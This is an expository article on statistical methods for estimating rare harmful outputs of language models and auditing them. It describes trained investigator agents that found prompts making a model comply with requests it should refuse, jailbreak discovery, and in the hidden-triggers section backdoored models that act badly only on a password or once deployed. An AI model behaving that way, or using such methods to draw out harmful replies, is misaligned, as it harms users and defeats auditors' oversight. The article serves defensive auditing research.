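In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested how well such estimates work when the true rate is known, using three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Each of their eight priors draws the tokens of a prompt independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and others produce jumbled English words, Spanish words or Python code. Each output was a single token chosen by greedy decoding.

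The true rates came from running each model on $2^{32}$ random prompts, or about 4.3 billion. The tests covered up to 256 output tokens per prior, with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

One of their estimators uses Metropolis–Hastings to draw prompts in proportion to

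$$q(x) \propto p_0(x)\, \exp\!\big(M_t(x)/T\big),$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the model's raw score for the target token $t$, before the model converts its scores to probabilities. This resembles a tempered posterior, with the raw score in place of the log-likelihood. At each step, the program chooses a position at random and uses a gradient to propose a new token there. It then gives each visited prompt the weight $p_0(x)/q(x)$ if the model outputs $t$, and zero if not.

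These weights require the normalising constant of $q$. Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same samples, using the fact that the average of $\exp(-M_t(x)/T)$ over $q$ is one over the constant. This method is generally fragile because the average can depend heavily on prompts with low scores, which the chain rarely visits. In these experiments, however, they found that most of the error came from other steps.

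Their other importance sampler adjusts the probability of each token separately, ignoring interactions between tokens. The remaining two estimators do not search for prompts that produce the target token. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other records the model's internal activations on random prompts and splits each activation into two parts. It then combines parts from different prompts to turn 65,000 recorded activations into about four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token.

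The loss in the table is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

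Metropolis–Hastings was the best method for the two larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in them. It was still imprecise, with a loss of 1.48, the same as an estimator that was always about 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. On the four-layer model, the loss for Metropolis–Hastings ranged from 0.55 to 2.30 depending on the prior.

These scores are also better than an auditor could expect in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known rates, which nobody would have in a real audit. They made this adjustment because many of the estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite.

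*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* revisited the same models and priors in July 2026, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and so needs no such adjustment. The two importance samplers often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, a new method that samples activations instead of prompts was the most accurate on two of the models and tied on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, the method that recombines activations did better because it tends to overestimate.

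Wu and Hilton explain why an estimator that finds no prompts could still be valuable. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, a code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. No search will find a prompt that produces a chosen code, but the rate at which prompts produce it is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. They also point out that any search method can become an importance sampler if one can compute the probability that it produces each prompt.

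### From single tokens to whole replies

Work in 2026 has extended rare-event estimation to complete replies from much larger models, mostly for one prompt at a time. *Estimating Tail Risks* modifies a model's activations so that it answers harmful requests more often, samples replies from the modified model, and weights each reply by its probability under the original model relative to the modified one.

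A modified model may almost never produce some of the harmful replies that the original would give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that these replies have unusually large weights when they do appear. If none appears, the estimate is too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and periodically shift the sampling budget toward unfinished replies that seem more likely to lead to the rare event.

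An accurate rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rates for other prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, harmless-looking rewrites of a request sometimes changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 prompts have a rate of one in a million and the other has a rate of one in 100. The average is about 11 in a million, and that one prompt contributes 91% of it. An auditor who tests 100 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing every prompt with the higher rate, and would then report an average about 11 times too low.

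One response is to extrapolate. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* starts from the difference in scale between deployment and tests, which may cover thousands of examples. *Estimating Rare Events* describes the approach as measuring how often each test query produces a behaviour, then using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries. Another response is to train a model to find the bad prompts.

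### Investigator agents

Li and colleagues call their prompt-writers *investigators*. They begin with supervised training and a first round of preference training. Later rounds penalise the prompts of earlier investigators, following the *Frank–Wolfe* algorithm, a standard optimisation method.

Their full objective rewards the entropy of the investigator $q$ with a weight $\beta_1$ and fluency with a weight $\beta_2$. One can rearrange it as

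$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(y \mid x)] + (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\, H(q) - \beta_2\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy. Preference training can handle a fixed reward with a KL penalty, but the extra entropy is not a fixed reward, because the value of each prompt depends on how often $q$ already writes it. Frank–Wolfe replaces this term with a linear approximation around the current investigator $q_{\text{old}}$. The reward for the next round is then

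$$\log p(y \mid x) - (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\, \log q_{\text{old}}(x \mid y).$$

After the round, the program adds the new investigator to a weighted mixture of all the earlier ones.

In the experiment on web text, $\beta_1 - \beta_2$ was 0.5. Suppose the old investigator writes one "repeat after me" prompt with probability $e^{-10}$ and a particular opening of a quotation with probability $e^{-60}$. Their bonuses are 5 and 30, so the quotation gets the higher reward unless the output's log-likelihood given the quotation is more than 25 below its log-likelihood given the repetition prompt.

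Another test used 50 requests that a model should refuse. The investigators searched for prompts that would make Llama 3.1 8B begin its reply as if complying, and a separate grader checked whether the reply was harmful. With 25 attempts per request, the supervised investigator succeeded on 42% of the requests. After preference training, it succeeded on 98%, with an entropy of 0.30. The mixture also succeeded on 98%, but with an entropy of 2.08.

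Li and colleagues then replaced the exact string with a written description. One set of 3,600 descriptions asked for replies that support a common misconception, and another set of 3,804 asked for replies that show signs of a psychological disorder. They trained one model to write replies that fit a description and another to write prompts for those replies. In Bayesian terms, if the judge considers only the reply, then

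$$p(x \mid S) = \sum_y p(x \mid y)\, p(y \mid S),$$

where $S$ is the described behaviour. One can therefore sample a reply that shows the behaviour, then a prompt for that reply. The sampled replies must also be ones that the target would plausibly give, in the right proportions, and a model trained to please the judge may not provide this. Training a single investigator directly on the judge's score worked much less well.

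With 25 attempts per description, the mixture succeeded on 85% of the misconceptions and 81% of the disorders. The supervised investigators had already succeeded on 82% and 76%, so most of the success did not depend on the later stages. An auditor can also infer little from these figures about how often a single attempt succeeds. If all the misconceptions were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 6.6% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 82% in 25 attempts.

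### Propensity bounds

A judge's score changes the inference problem because many different replies can count as successes. Let $s(x, y)$ be the probability that the judge accepts reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The likelihood of a prompt becomes its average score,

$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[s(x, y)],$$

and the posterior is proportional to $p_0(x)\, r(x)$. Unlike the likelihood of a fixed text, $r(x)$ has to be estimated from sampled replies, and if the behaviour is rare, all of them may score zero. A search then can't tell which of two prompts is closer to working.

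Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, introduced the *propensity bound* in 2025 to solve this problem. A second model, $g$, writes replies that show the behaviour more readily than the target's do. The same argument that gave the lower bound on $\log Z$ now gives

$$\log r(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log s(x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log g(y \mid x)\big].$$

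The first term gives more weight to replies that fit the description, and the other two correct for how much less likely the target is to write them.

Suppose that after one prompt, $g$ typically writes replies with $\log s = -0.1$ and log-probabilities of $-28$ under $g$ and $-40$ under the target. The bound is $-12.1$, a rate of about one in 180,000. If a new prompt raises the target's log-probability to $-35$ and nothing else changes, the bound rises to $-7.1$, about one in 1,200. Twenty ordinary replies to either prompt would probably show nothing, but the bound shows that the second prompt is better.

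According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce trained agents with this bound to write realistic prompts for Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They found previously unreported behaviours, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses the same reward but also draws an ordinary reply from the target for each prompt. The second model's replies help while successes are rare, and the target's ordinary replies help once the prompts begin to work.

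The bound on $\log r(x)$ does not include the prior, so it measures how readily a prompt leads to a behaviour, regardless of how likely anyone is to send that prompt. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about this research, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann says that the methods find situations that bring out a behaviour but do not show how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulators of users. An auditor who has a prior $p_0$ and a prompt-writer $q$ can add $\log p_0(x) - \log q(x)$ inside the average, which combines the two bounds into a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall rate.

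A graded score makes the result harder to interpret, because Transluce's bound concerns both how often and how much replies satisfy a description. For example, a model whose replies are all slightly sycophantic, scoring 0.1 each, has the same average as a model that is very sycophantic in one reply out of ten, scoring 1, and scores 0 in the rest. An auditor who wants to know how often replies satisfy the description therefore needs a judge that answers yes or no.

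### Hidden triggers

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only when the prompt contains a certain password. If the prior excludes prompts with that password, an exact sampler will never return one, and it will still pass every check. The computed rate will be correct for that prior but misleading about users who know the password.

Wu and Hilton consider a similar case, a model that behaves well in training and badly once it detects that it has been deployed. They suggest a prior that gives at least a tiny probability to every prompt the model could receive in deployment. Avoiding false alarms would then require a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could not meet it by accident.

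Under a prior that draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, a particular 12-token password in a fixed position has probability $10^{-60}$. If ordinary prompts lead to the harmful answer by chance once in $10^{12}$ replies, the password contributes a negligible part of the harmful-answer rate and of the posterior, so even exact inference would not reveal it. A prior this wide also does not resemble what users send, so the rate it gives is not the rate users would see.

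Auditors can look for better sources of prompts. *AuditBench* (2026) tests an investigator agent on models with deliberately hidden behaviours. One of the agent's tools has the target model write user messages. If training taught the model what its trigger looks like, the trigger might appear in those messages much more often than in prompts drawn from any general prior.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. For a sampler, this is a problem with the prior, because the audit's prompts may look more like tests than users' prompts do. The same prompt leads to the same distribution of replies in an audit as in deployment, provided that everything else the model receives, including the system prompt, is also the same.

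### Mistakes by the judge

When the behaviour is rare, even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million replies and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. About 999 of every 1,000 flagged replies are then harmless, so even a perfect posterior sampler returns mostly prompts whose replies the judge wrongly flags. Optimisation can make this worse by searching for prompts on which the judge errs.

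Li and colleagues acknowledge that the grader for harmful requests gave some false positives. For the misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B was both the target and the judge. One of their printed successes is about the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt was a first-person story by someone who had just been bitten, and the model continued it. The judge counted this as support for the misconception, but many readers would call it fiction.

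An auditor can use posterior samples to correct the judge's estimated failure rate for false alarms. Suppose that rate is one in 1,000, and people read 100 sampled pairs of prompts and replies and agree with the judge on four. The corrected rate is then about 4 in 100,000. This works only if prompts are sampled in proportion to their posterior probability, so it would not work with the best prompts from a search. The corrected rate also leaves out any failures that the judge did not flag.

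### When a search finds nothing

If an auditor draws 3,000 random prompts from the prior, samples one reply to each, and never sees $y$, they can state with 95% confidence that $y$ occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 replies to such prompts. A failed search for prompts that produce $y$ gives no such limit, even if it used far more computation. The importance samplers tested in *Estimating Rare Events* often returned zero for tokens that brute-force sampling had shown to be possible.

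Tests on models with planted behaviours can show what a method is able to find, but the results apply only to behaviours that are about as easy to find. One search sometimes recovered a one-token password but never one of two or three tokens, so its failure on a new model would not be evidence against a password longer than one token.

A failed search is also weaker evidence if the developer has already used the same method to train the model against bad outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* trains a sampler to find bad outputs so that further training can make them less likely. If the same sampler later finds nothing, bad outputs may have become rare in general, or only the kinds that the sampler can find may have become rare. An auditor should check with a different method.

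The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that its rough frequency estimates come from a search aimed at interesting failures, with scenarios often tailored to the models its researchers were testing at the time. Another model's rate may be lower partly because nobody found the version of the scenario most likely to make it fail. An auditor can compare two models fairly by estimating both rates under the same prior, with a separate sampler for each model.
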